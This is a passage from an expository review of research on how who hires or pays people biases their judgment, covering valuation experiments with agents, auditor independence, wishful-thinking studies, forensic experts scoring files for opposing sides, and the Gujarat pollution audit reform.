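In the second experiment, the two sides disagreed as much in private as in public, so there is no sign that the agents exaggerated to benefit their principals. In the third, the private gap between the sides was narrower than either public gap, so some of the public disagreement may have been exaggerated. The comparison is rough, though, because a price limit is not the same as a valuation.

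The agents knew their role had affected them. In the second experiment, they rated the bias in their private valuations at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. But when they had to estimate the bias in dollars, they accounted for only about an eighth of the gap between the two sides, and agents in the third experiment accounted for about a third. Unlike people in the research on the bias blind spot, who denied being biased, these agents admitted a bias but underestimated it. Correcting for the bias they could see would therefore have left most of it in place.

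The agents' bets in the third experiment suggest slightly more insight into their own accuracy than Moore and colleagues allow, who could not distinguish the bets from random ones. Of the 56 agents, 57 percent bet and 25 percent were accurate enough to win. The published percentages imply that 11 of the 14 accurate agents bet, compared with 21 of the 42 inaccurate ones. The article's test (χ² = 3.5) corresponds to a p of about .06, just short of significance. Agents with good estimates may have had some idea that they were good, but half of those with poor estimates were also confident enough to bet on them.

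Two comparisons involving the third experiment are weak evidence that money may matter after all. First, its agents, all on a fixed fee, were $5.2 million apart, while the agents in the second experiment, most of whom stood to gain from pleasing their principals, were $7.8 million apart. This comparison is between separate experiments, and the difference is well within chance. Second, the buyers and sellers themselves, who unlike their agents earned more from a better price, were $7.4 million apart in their private valuations, at $18.4 million and $11.0 million, when paid for accuracy. (The article's table labels these figures as public valuations, but the text gives $18.2 million and $12.6 million for those.) The buyers and sellers may have leaned further than their agents because the company was theirs to buy or sell.

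### Moral seduction

A single-session experiment can capture only the beginning of what happens between an auditor and a client. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe how it might continue through a process they call moral seduction. The pressure to go along with a client builds gradually, and most professionals don't notice that it is changing their conclusions.

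Suppose a client uses an accounting method that is barely within the rules, and its auditor decides not to object. The next year, the client slightly breaks the rules. Objecting now would raise the question of why she accepted the method before, so she says nothing. In the third year she approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth year she and the client are hiding what they have done. At each step, speaking up would mean an immediate and certain loss of income and of goodwill from people she works with every day, while the penalty for silence is uncertain and far off. People often risk a larger loss to avoid a certain one.

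Moore, Tetlock and colleagues hypothesize that Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose collapse brought Andersen down, through a sequence that began as sincere bias and ended as strategic distortion. The same auditor might honestly deny wrongdoing in one year and lie about it two years later. The laboratory findings support the first step, in which an honest person reads ambiguous evidence in a client's favor. They don't test the escalation, because that would require following the same auditors over several years.

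The theory explains why the four are pessimistic about punishment. During hearings in 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, looked for an email or memo that would show an auditor knowingly distorting an audit. An auditor who thinks she is being fair will never write one. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement to the SEC, Bazerman and Loewenstein urged it to "forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions" and to remove the conflicts of interest instead. Their opening example does not fit the argument very well. Partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers had kept investments in companies the firm audited, although the rules plainly forbade it and regulators had warned that they would check. Unconscious bias can explain a generous reading of an ambiguous account more easily than the breaking of a clear rule after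 a warning.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues propose five changes. Audit firms would sell only audits. A client would hire a firm for a fixed term, perhaps five years, could not dismiss it during that term, and would then have to change firms. Nobody who worked on an audit could take a job with the client. Auditors would make their own assessments before seeing the company's, or at least independently. The board's audit committee would choose the auditors instead of management. For readers who dislike so much regulation, they describe Joshua Ronen's proposal to replace compulsory audits with compulsory insurance against misleading accounts. The insurers, who would pay for any errors, would hire the auditors.

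The three experiments support some of these changes better than others. If the role matters more than the pay, ending the sale of other services would achieve little as long as the company still chose its auditor. Ronen's proposal would change the most, because it gives the auditor a new employer with a reason to want the truth. The first experiment does not support making auditors produce their own figures. Half the participants did so before they judged the company's accounting and half afterward, and the order made no significant difference. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that research is mixed on whether changing audit firms improves audits or, because a new auditor knows less about the client, makes them worse.

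### The economists' reply

In the economic models that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues criticize, an auditor shades a report deliberately, after deciding that keeping the client is worth the risk of a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. Higher penalties should then produce more honest audits. Antle, Griffin and colleagues (1997), in *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence*, argue that the existing risks already give auditors strong reasons to stay independent. The six largest firms spent more than $1 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defense in 1993. Damage to a firm's reputation with one client also threatens its income from all the others, and the six firms' audit revenues exceeded $6 billion in 1996. Of 610 claims against them that an insurance broker tracked, at most three alleged that selling other services had compromised an auditor's independence.

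Antle and colleagues wrote their analysis for the accountants' professional body, which wanted looser rules on independence, so they too were working for a client with a stake in the answer. That doesn't refute their analysis, but their evidence from lawsuits is weak because a claim usually needs specific proof, and bias that the auditor herself doesn't notice leaves little trace. The risk to the firm may also matter less to the person doing the audit, since losing one client out of hundreds does the firm little harm but may do the partner in charge of that account a lot.

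The reply is stronger on the laboratory evidence. The $3 bonus apparently came with the private report, after the agents had read the file and advised their principals. By Kunda's account, that was too late to make them read the file more fairly. Auditors, by contrast, know about the risk of lawsuits before they open a client's books. The experiments therefore show only that a small, late reward didn't remove sincere bias, not that the prospect of liability can't reduce it.

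Pressure from colleagues might help as well. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King, 2000), 44 pairs of students played a game in which one was a manager who could steal from investors and the other was an auditor who had to guess how much. A low guess meant a cheaper audit but a risk of paying damages. In some pairs, the manager could make non-binding promises and build a good record in early rounds, when honesty cost nothing. Auditors in those pairs chose the most trusting guess 68 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent otherwise, and the managers stole more.

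King then put some of the auditors in groups. They wore name tags, worked together on a quiz, and learned that their group would find out who had paid the most in damages. With the same promises from managers, their rate of trust fell to 48 percent, close to the original 42. King concluded that group pressure neutralizes the bias and that Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein were wrong to call impartial auditing impossible. But auditors in groups who received no promises trusted only 31 percent of the time, so the promises still raised trust by 17 points, compared with 26 points without a group. The groups mainly made everyone more suspicious, which offset the managers' influence without removing it. Group pressure could still be useful in an audit firm, as long as the colleagues whose opinion matters care more about accuracy than about fees.

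Evidence from real audits fits the economists' view better. *Does Size Matter?*, a 2000 study of how large clients affect auditors' reports, found that among companies in possible financial trouble, auditors were more likely to warn that the company might not survive if it was a large client. Large clients also had less room for manipulation in their accounts. Both findings are the opposite of what we would expect if fees bought leniency, and the auditors seem to have been protecting their reputations. Fox School of Business' *A balancing act* describes a later study of clients whose finances looked risky, which found that auditors were more likely to resign when the client was influential.

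These findings are evidence against the idea that bias grows with the size of the fee. They are much weaker evidence about bias that comes simply from being the company's auditor, because large and small clients all hire their own auditors, so comparing them would not reveal leniency that auditors show to every client. Detecting that leniency would require changing who hires and pays the auditor, as researchers later did with pollution auditors.

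## Experiments in which money is the only stake

The litigants in the Texas case and the agents who valued E-Settle all had a side. Moore and colleagues varied the agents' pay and saw no clear effect on their private valuations, but they all worked for a buyer or a seller. A cleaner test is to pay people based on how an event turns out, without giving them anyone to please or a position to argue. If they then judge the profitable outcome more likely than they otherwise would, economists call it wishful thinking. The evidence for wishful thinking is less consistent than the evidence for role effects.

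### Farmers and Bakers

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of wheat prices that ended before day 100 and asked them to forecast the price on that day. "Farmers" had spent £4,000 growing wheat and would sell it at the day-100 price. "Bakers" would sell their bread for £16,000 and had to buy the wheat at the day-100 price. The price always lay between £4,000 and £16,000, and each £1,000 of notional profit was worth £1 in cash, so a final price of £12,000 paid a Farmer £8 and a Baker £4. In the standard sessions, an accurate forecast earned up to £1 more. Each student forecast twelve charts, and Mayraz paid them for one, drawn at random.

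Farmers' forecasts were £452 higher than Bakers' on average (standard error £123), although both groups had seen the same charts. The gap is less than 4 percent of the possible range, but one this large would rarely arise by chance (p = .0002).

The true gap may be larger, because a cautious Farmer has a reason to hedge by forecasting a lower price than she expects. She is already well paid if the price is high, so she would rather win the accuracy bonus when it is low. Mayraz excluded thirteen students who admitted afterward that they had not always reported their best guess. With them included, the gap is £390.

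Mayraz found a larger bias among the students who were more confident in their forecasts, with a gap of £628 against £276 for the rest. The gap was also larger among those who thought market prices predictable. Neither difference is firmly established (p = .07 and .10), but both count against the objection that forecasting a price from a chart is hopeless, so a Farmer may as well write down the number she would enjoy. If that explained the bias, it should be largest among the least confident students.

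Mayraz also wanted to know whether people would drop a pleasant belief if it cost them more. He compared two models. In the first, by Brunnermeier and Parker, a person's belief strikes the best balance between the pleasure of looking forward to a good outcome and the cost of being wrong. Let κ be the stake (how much the payoff changes with the price), σ² the variance of the forecast, α the scale of the accuracy bonus, and η the weight the person puts on anticipation, with 1 − η left for the money itself. Shifting the forecast by b in the pleasant direction adds ηκb of anticipation and costs (1 − η)αb²/2σ² in expected bonus. The best shift is

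b = [η / (1 − η)] × κσ² / α

so a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. In Mayraz's own model, desire affects the belief while it is forming, and no weighing of costs takes place. The shift is

b = ψκσ²

where ψ measures how optimistic the person is. The bonus does not appear in the formula.

Mayraz also ran sessions with a maximum bonus of £2 or £5. The gap between Farmers and Bakers was £298 with the £1 bonus, about £560 with £2 and £645 with £5. The increase could easily be chance, but the data reject a fall in the gap to one fifth (p = .014 for the predictions at all three levels). His estimates also count against a fall by half between £1 and £5, but don't rule out a fall by a quarter. Participants knew about the bonus before they saw any chart, so it could affect how they read the evidence. The $3 offered to Moore and colleagues' agents may have come too late to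 do that.

Both models imply that bias grows with uncertainty, and it did. The gap was £635 on the six charts that students found hardest to forecast, compared with £269 on the other six.

Mayraz's paper remained unpublished, and when Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) tried to repeat its result, they found the opposite, that people leaned toward the outcome that paid them less. A single laboratory result that reverses when repeated would normally deserve little weight. A larger set of experiments suggests why this one might be unstable.

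### Losses, gains and unclear evidence

Laboratory experiments on wishful thinking have mostly offered prizes, but people who avoid a medical test or underrate their risk of infection are keeping something bad out of mind. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) therefore threatened people with losses. In their first experiment, a striped patch flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds and participants said whether it leaned left or right. They knew beforehand which direction was dangerous, meaning that a patch leaning that way brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds, whatever they answered. They earned money for accuracy, and the dangerous direction changed from time to time, so a habit of seeing patches lean left could not produce the result.

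Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. Someone who always answers "safe" scores 100, and an unbiased person scores 0 on average. The later experiments replaced the shock with money.

| Experiment | Participants | What they had to judge | What depended on the pattern | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
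| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether red or blue dots were in the majority | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, loss version | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.50 | about 14 |
| 5, gain version | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Gain of £0.50 | about −5 |

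The fifth experiment is the most informative about money. Participants in the loss version began with £16 and lost 50p whenever the bad pattern appeared, while those in the gain version began with nothing and gained 50p whenever the good pattern appeared. The possible totals over 32 rounds were identical, but participants in the loss version saw fewer bad patterns than there were, and those in the gain version saw slightly too few good ones. Participants in the loss version also reported more anxiety and less excitement, which fits the explanation that people distort their beliefs to relieve dread.

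Hedging may explain the pessimism about gains. A participant who says she saw no gain collects the accuracy bonus only when the gain doesn't arrive. The pessimism was small and no longer significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, as this explanation would predict. Participants could hedge in the same way in the loss version, but Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to notice the hedge when it means offsetting a loss with a prize.

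In each of the first four experiments, wishful thinking was stronger when the pattern was harder to make out. With the electric shocks, the bias was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest, and it was significant only for the hardest. Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning, that people believe only what they can find reasons for, seems to hold even for a judgment made in a fraction of a second.

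Paying people for accuracy did little by itself. Engelmann and colleagues raised the payment from €1 to €20 in the first experiment and from 5p to £10 in the third and fourth. People responded more slowly and said they concentrated harder, so they had evidently noticed the money. In the first three experiments, they became neither more accurate nor less wishful. In the second, they identified loss patterns correctly 60.3 percent of the time when a correct answer could earn £8, compared with 71.2 percent in rounds with no possible loss. The difference lowered their expected bonus by about 87p.

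The dot task was different because participants had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots and could count them. About half said they never did. Among the 38 percent who said they sometimes counted, the larger bonus reduced wishful thinking. The 9 percent who said they always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed no significant bias at either level of pay. Participants chose whether to count, so those who did may differ from the rest in other ways, but this doesn't affect the comparison of high and low pay within the "sometimes" group. Pay seems to help when it leads people to gather better evidence. That would explain why Mayraz's larger bonus failed, since looking longer at a price chart doesn't make the future price clear.

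Some of this bias could come from tie-breaking. A participant who has no idea which way the patch leaned loses nothing by choosing the answer she prefers, however large the bonus. This would produce a bias that is strongest for unclear patterns and doesn't change with pay, even if no one held a false belief. The first experiment addresses this, because participants also stated how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty. Someone who is at 50 percent and says so shows no bias on this measure, yet the measure gave results similar in size to the simple accuracy scores. The online experiments dropped the confidence question, and the 16.5 points come from one of them, so part of that larger figure could be people settling ties in their own favor.

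Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl, who found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, but found no such effect on confidence or stated probabilities.

### News with known odds

*Belief updating* (Barron 2020) removed most of the vagueness. Participants learned the exact starting odds of two possible states, which ranged from one in six to five in six. They then received a series of hints, each more likely to be right than wrong, and reported a probability after each one. Both states paid the same for some participants, while for others one state paid a larger bonus, so each hint was good or bad news.

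Suppose the odds start even and hints are right two times in three. A good hint should raise the probability of the good state to 67 percent, and a bad hint should then return it to 50. Someone who gives good hints 1.2 times their proper weight and bad hints 0.8 times ends at 57 percent instead. Barron looked for such a difference and found none. On average, people came close to Bayes' rule, the formula that gives the correct probabilities. Individuals departed from it in various ways, but he found no sizeable group that favored good news. He also measured how each person's reports responded to the payment scheme and corrected for it, so hedging is less likely to have hidden a bias here than in Mayraz's data.

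Coutts's *Good News and Bad News are Still News* (2017) compared news about participants themselves, news about money and neutral news. He did not find that participants gave good news more weight, and if anything they gave more weight to bad news. His *Testing models of belief bias* (2019) returned to Mayraz's question, varying both the prizes attached to events and the pay for accuracy. According to Engelmann and colleagues, wishful thinking appeared in one of his three tasks, and higher accuracy pay did not reduce it.

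People who rate their own performance too highly may be overestimating their ability, or they may just expect good things to happen. In *Can Wishful Thinking Explain Evidence for Overconfidence?*, Gneezy, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) kept the usual format of overconfidence experiments but removed the participants' performance from it. Wishful thinking then looked like a possible explanation only for the most optimistic people. More generally, people showed conservatism: they changed their beliefs too little in response to evidence.

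Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that having a stake in an event arouses people, whether they hope for it or fear it, and that they mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. De Molière and Harris (2016) could not reproduce the effect, and their meta-analysis favored the hypothesis that there is none.

Barron's null result is compatible with the findings on losses, because his participants knew the odds, stood to gain a bonus, and could in principle calculate the right answer. It does rule out a general tendency to overestimate the probability of whichever outcome pays more. Mayraz described such a tendency when he summarized his own findings, suggesting that wishful thinking affects "any and all" subjective beliefs.

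### Commissions

A Farmer's belief makes waiting for the price more pleasant, but its only possible practical effect is to lose her the bonus. A convenient belief is more useful to an adviser on commission, because it lets her take the money without feeling that she has cheated her client. Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues studied such advisers in *Bribing the Self*, where the advisers did not have to argue for an employer.

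Learning of the commission early shifted the advisers' beliefs as well as their recommendations, so the money did more than make their advice insincere. The experiment is the clearest evidence to set against the null result on pay among Moore and colleagues' agents.

Money may have had a clearer effect here than in Barron's experiment because the motive was different. There is more experimental evidence that people deceive themselves to protect their moral self-image, or to be more persuasive, than that they deceive themselves about prizes that arrive by chance. A concern for self-image would also explain why the advisers' bias depended on having some justification. An adviser who knows that the other investment is better in every respect can still recommend the one that earns her a commission, but she can no longer think of her advice as honest.

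### Assets handed out at random

An investor holds an asset for weeks or years, unlike a Farmer, whose position lasts a few minutes. Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021), in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, gave people goods to own and compared how owners and non-owners responded to the same information about them. Owners became more optimistic than non-owners after good news and more pessimistic after bad news, whereas wishful thinking would lead them to discount bad news. Non-owners updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Hartzmark and colleagues argue that people pay more attention to what they own and so give too much weight to the latest signal about it.

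If that result is general, owning shares would make a person's opinion of a company more volatile, and rosier only while the news is good. The same shareholder could be biased in the company's favor during a long run of rising prices and against it during a slump.

In *Valuing Peace*, a field experiment, Jha and Shayo (2019) gave Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to randomly chosen voters before Israel's 2015 election and paid them to trade for several weeks. These voters shifted toward parties more supportive of the peace process. Self-interested voting does not explain the shift, because no single vote could noticeably change the price of a share. The assets also made people more aware of what conflict costs the economy, so some of the change may have been learning by people who now had a reason to follow the markets. The experiment shows that a financial stake can change political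 opinion, but not that the new opinion was more biased than the old one, because there is no independent standard for how an informed person ought to vote.

Trading can also spread bias from one person to another. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, distinguishes wishful thinking from wishful betting, which means staking more money on hoped-for events without necessarily thinking them more likely. Earlier research found much stronger evidence for wishful betting than for wishful thinking. In Seybert's laboratory markets, other traders mistook the heavy bets for good information, so their beliefs shifted toward the hoped-for outcome, and trading made the bias worse. Wishful betting also makes insiders' share purchases harder to interpret, because a manager may buy her own company's shares out of a wish to see it succeed, even if she privately rates its chances no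 higher than anyone else does.

### When money alone changes a belief

The effect appears most dependably when people face a loss, when the evidence is hard to read, and when they cannot easily get better evidence. It also appears when a belief makes it easier to do something profitable that would otherwise feel dishonest, provided that people know about the profit before judging. It is weak or absent when people know the odds and stand only to win a prize, and it shrinks when they check the evidence carefully. The main exception is Mayraz's Farmers and Bakers, who showed the effect although they stood to gain rather than lose, and theirs is the result that failed to replicate.

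The bias also varies between people. When Engelmann and colleagues split each participant's rounds in half, wishful thinking in one half correlated at about 0.5 with wishful thinking in the other. Most participants leaned toward the outcome they hoped for, and some leaned the other way too consistently for noise to be a likely explanation. An average effect of a few points can therefore hide a minority with a large bias.

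None of these experiments shows what happens when the stake is a large part of someone's wealth. Mayraz's formula predicts that bias is proportional to the stake, but his test of this, which halved the payoffs, was inconclusive. In the second experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, a loss fifty times as large raised reported anxiety but increased wishful thinking by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. Bias cannot stay proportional at every stake. If a stake of £1 for every £1,000 of the wheat price moves a forecast by £226, half the gap between Farmers and Bakers, then a stake a thousand times as large would move it by £226,000, in a market where the price never exceeds £16,000. The experiments with threatened losses suggest that bias may level off at quite small sums, at a limit set by how vague the evidence is.

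## Professionals whose payer was changed: forensic experts and pollution auditors

Most of the experiments so far paid students or volunteers small sums for an unfamiliar task. Two others changed who hired professionals for work they were trained to do. In the first, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored sex offenders' files for what they believed was either the prosecution or the defense. In the second, a central fund paid pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, instead of the factories they audited paying them.

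### The same files, scored for opposite sides

Some US states can confine a sex offender in a mental hospital after his prison term if a court finds him too dangerous to release. Both sides in these cases hire experts, who often disagree. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a 2008 study of 23 Texas trials in which prosecution experts gave much higher scores on a psychopathy test than defense experts did. *Investigating the Role of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised in United States Case Law* (DeMatteo, Edens and colleagues) reports an average gap of 7 points on the same test, which has a maximum score of 40.

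Selection could produce such gaps, because lawyers can look for experts who already agree with them, and experts choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Most would work for any party, but 9 percent would work only for the defense. Psychologists who supported the death penalty less were more likely to refuse to work for the prosecution.

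Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to remove selection effects. They offered experienced forensic clinicians a free two-day course on two risk instruments if they agreed to score case files later for $100 per file. When 108 came back, a retired lawyer spent 15 minutes explaining the supposed case. He told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defense. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) gives some of his script. He told the prosecution group that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend, and the defense group that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He hinted to both groups that good work could lead to more work. All the experts then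 scored the same files from real cases. Four guessed the truth, and the researchers discarded their scores.

The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) leaves more to the scorer's judgment than the Static-99R, which mostly counts facts in the record, such as age and earlier convictions. PCL-R scorers must judge character, such as whether the offender is glib or superficially charming. In the table, the effect size is the difference between the two sides' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

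| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 40 | 12 |
| Effect size of the side, by file | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Pairs of opposing experts in which the prosecution's score was higher by more than two standard errors | 29% | 18–20% |

In the three main files, prosecution experts scored offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than defense experts did. The fourth offender was so low in psychopathy that bias had less room to show. On the Static-99R, the gap was statistically significant in only one of the four files. Working for one side therefore affected scores more on the PCL-R, which leaves more to the scorer's judgment, as Kunda's theory predicts for ambiguous evidence.

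The benchmark for the last row of the table seems too low. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as if each pair had met at a trial. On the PCL-R, two standard errors are about six points, and Marcus Boccaccini told the magazine that normal variation should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3 percent of pairs. But a standard error describes the error in one score, and a pair contains two. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the right figure is about 8 percent.

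These experts also disagreed with colleagues on their own side more than the instrument's standard error would suggest. For one offender, prosecution experts gave scores from about 12 to 35. A three-point gap between the sides with an effect size of 0.7 implies that, even without bias, the prosecution expert would score an offender more than six points above the defense expert in about 16 percent of pairs. Working for opposite sides roughly doubled the number of these large disagreements. This is a serious problem for a court, but much of the disagreement would remain if the experts worked for neither side.

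Stricter scoring rules may also move the bias to a later step, when the expert tells the court what the score means. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, asked 109 experts how they did this. Those who usually worked for the defense preferred to compare the offender with a routine sample and to quote reoffending rates over five years. Those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred a high-risk sample and rates over ten years, which make the same score look more alarming. These experts were not assigned to a side, so their reporting habits may partly explain which side hires them.

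### Did the experts believe their scores?

The scores may not have matched the experts' private judgments. A psychologist could have thought an offender deserved 24 points and written 27. The experts expected the lawyer who had hired them to use their scores, nobody paid them for accuracy, and they had some reason to please the lawyer if they wanted more work.

The researchers think that most of the bias was sincere. In follow-up surveys described in their project report on Grantome, the experts all agreed that this kind of allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it. Clinicians in public service thought private practitioners were more vulnerable, and older clinicians thought the same of younger ones. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) call this a blind spot in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, though experts who were knowingly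 biased would probably have given the same answers.

The difference between the instruments doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who wanted to help the prosecution without getting into trouble would sooner exaggerate an offender's superficial charm than his criminal record. The researchers checked whether a few grossly biased experts had produced the effect and found that they had not, but many honest experts may each have shaded their scores a little.

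Some of the effect could be reasonable. If the prosecution really does bring only the most dangerous offenders to trial, a clinician who hears this has learned something about the man in the file. But the scoring rules require clinicians to score what the file shows about him, so the lawyer's remark should not have changed their scores on most items.

The best evidence that the bias is sincere still comes from Engel and Glöckner's students and Moore and colleagues' agents, who favored their side even when they were paid to be accurate. The forensic experiment shows that training and professional ethics don't prevent the bias, which appeared after only a 15-minute meeting. It doesn't isolate the effect of money, because both groups earned the same fee and heard the same hint about future work. The experts may have leaned toward a potential source of income or toward the team they had just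 joined.

### Later tests

Follow-up experiments mostly found the same tendency, but they are small. Short describes one by McAuliff and Arter (2016), which had 25 experts review a police interview with a child and varied both who had hired them and how suggestive the questioning was. Prosecution experts made a higher proportion of statements that helped the prosecution, with an effect size of 0.84. The study had only about six experts per condition, too few to show when the bias is worst, and summaries of it disagree on this point. Short reports a stronger effect when the interview was not blatantly flawed, but Palo Alto University titled its summary *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*.

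Short's first experiment included the neutral group that the 2013 study lacked. Of her 82 participants, some read only the transcript of a police interrogation, and others also read material from the prosecution or the defense. Those who read one side's material tended to agree with that side. But the material included an expert's report as well as emails with the lawyer, so they had also read arguments that the neutral group had not. In a second experiment, all 38 participants read the defense's material, and Short told half of them about an expert witness's duty to be impartial. This made no significant difference. With about 19 people in each group, the study could reliably have detected only a very large improvement, but the result matches the failure of reminders in the Texas case and in Spamann's classes.

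The result least favorable to the claim that payers bias experts' judgment comes from a 2026 experiment with mock expert witnesses in Germany. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* found that the hiring side had no significant effect on how credible the mock experts rated a witness, though it did affect which evidence they concentrated on. If that holds up, people may read selectively without reaching a different conclusion, at least on some tasks.

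### Readings just below the limit

Pollution auditors have less to interpret than psychologists, since a laboratory can measure the dust in a chimney. Since 1996, the most polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and take samples of air and water. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

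Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent independent engineers to a sample of plants from both groups to repeat the auditors' measurements. At the plants under the old system, auditors reported 93 percent of dust readings as within the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a range that is legal but not suspiciously low.

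The engineers' readings did not cluster in the same place, which is evidence against two innocent explanations for the clustering. If factories had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. A sincere bias toward the client would not lead an auditor to replace an excellent reading with a mediocre one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that proper sampling cost more than writing down a standard figure. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

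The main difference from the experts who scored offenders is that the evidence from the Gujarat audits points to fabrication, so the audits show strategic distortion much more clearly than sincere bias. An auditor who invented a reading might still have believed that the plant was within the limit, but he must have known that he hadn't measured it.

### A new payer and a second measurement

The reform had four parts:

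- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

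The table compares the auditors' readings with the engineers' at the end of the second year. The figures in its first two rows follow from Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: engineers | Reform: auditors | Reform: engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| All pollutants, at 75–100% of the limit | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |
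| Dust, at 75–100% of the limit | 73.0% | 18.9% | 39.1% | 14.5% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points. The reform cut this by roughly 80 percent, to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still put far too many dust readings just below the limit (last row).

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reform. Their misreporting therefore depended on who had hired them and who was checking. Recruiting more honest auditors cannot explain the improvement, and neither can a firm's general habits or income.

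The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, with the clearest fall in water pollution. This estimate is partly driven by a few very dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because only the dirtiest plants risked much from an accurate report. The regulator cut off electricity or issued a closure notice in less than 10 percent of cases for plants slightly over the limit, compared with more than 70 percent for plants at ten times the limit.

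### Why the remedy does not depend on sincerity

Moore and colleagues objected that criminal penalties miss auditors who don't know they are misreporting. For the others, a prosecutor has to prove that they knew. The Gujarat reform avoided both problems because engineers compared the auditor's number with another, and he lost money if his was wrong, whether or not he knew it.

Suppose two auditors both report 140 units of dust at a plant that emits 200, where the limit is 150. The first invented the figure to keep a client. Under the reform the plant can't rehire or dismiss him, so he gains nothing from the lie and risks a lower fee. The second took a careless sample and accepted the result because he wanted the plant to pass. He now has less reason to want that. He also learns from the comparison that his readings are too low, which he could not have learned by examining his conscience.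 Before the second year began, the researchers scored each auditor's first-year readings to show how the formula worked. So he knows about the accuracy payment before he takes his next sample, and Kunda's evidence suggests that is when it can reduce bias.

This only works if someone can independently find the right answer soon. In Gujarat, the typical repeat measurement came ten days after the audit. Nobody can check in ten days whether a sex offender would commit another crime, and if the court confines him, nobody will ever know. A court could have a second expert score the file without knowing which side had asked, which would at least reveal any bias toward the side that hired the first expert. Adams and Jung (2020), whose work Short describes, did something similar after the fact. They scored offenders from 261 Canadian sentencing decisions and found that prosecution experts had tended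 to give higher scores. They had too few defense experts to draw a conclusion about them.

Changing the payer without checking results might still reduce sincere bias if the bias comes from wanting to satisfy a particular client. The Gujarat experiment did not test this, because the auditors' new payer also checked their work.

### What came bundled together

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because their sample was too small to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. Auditors paid from a central pool would still have had reason to be lenient if factories could choose them. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had stayed below the cost of sampling. A higher fee without checks might only have given auditors more money for the same invented numbers.

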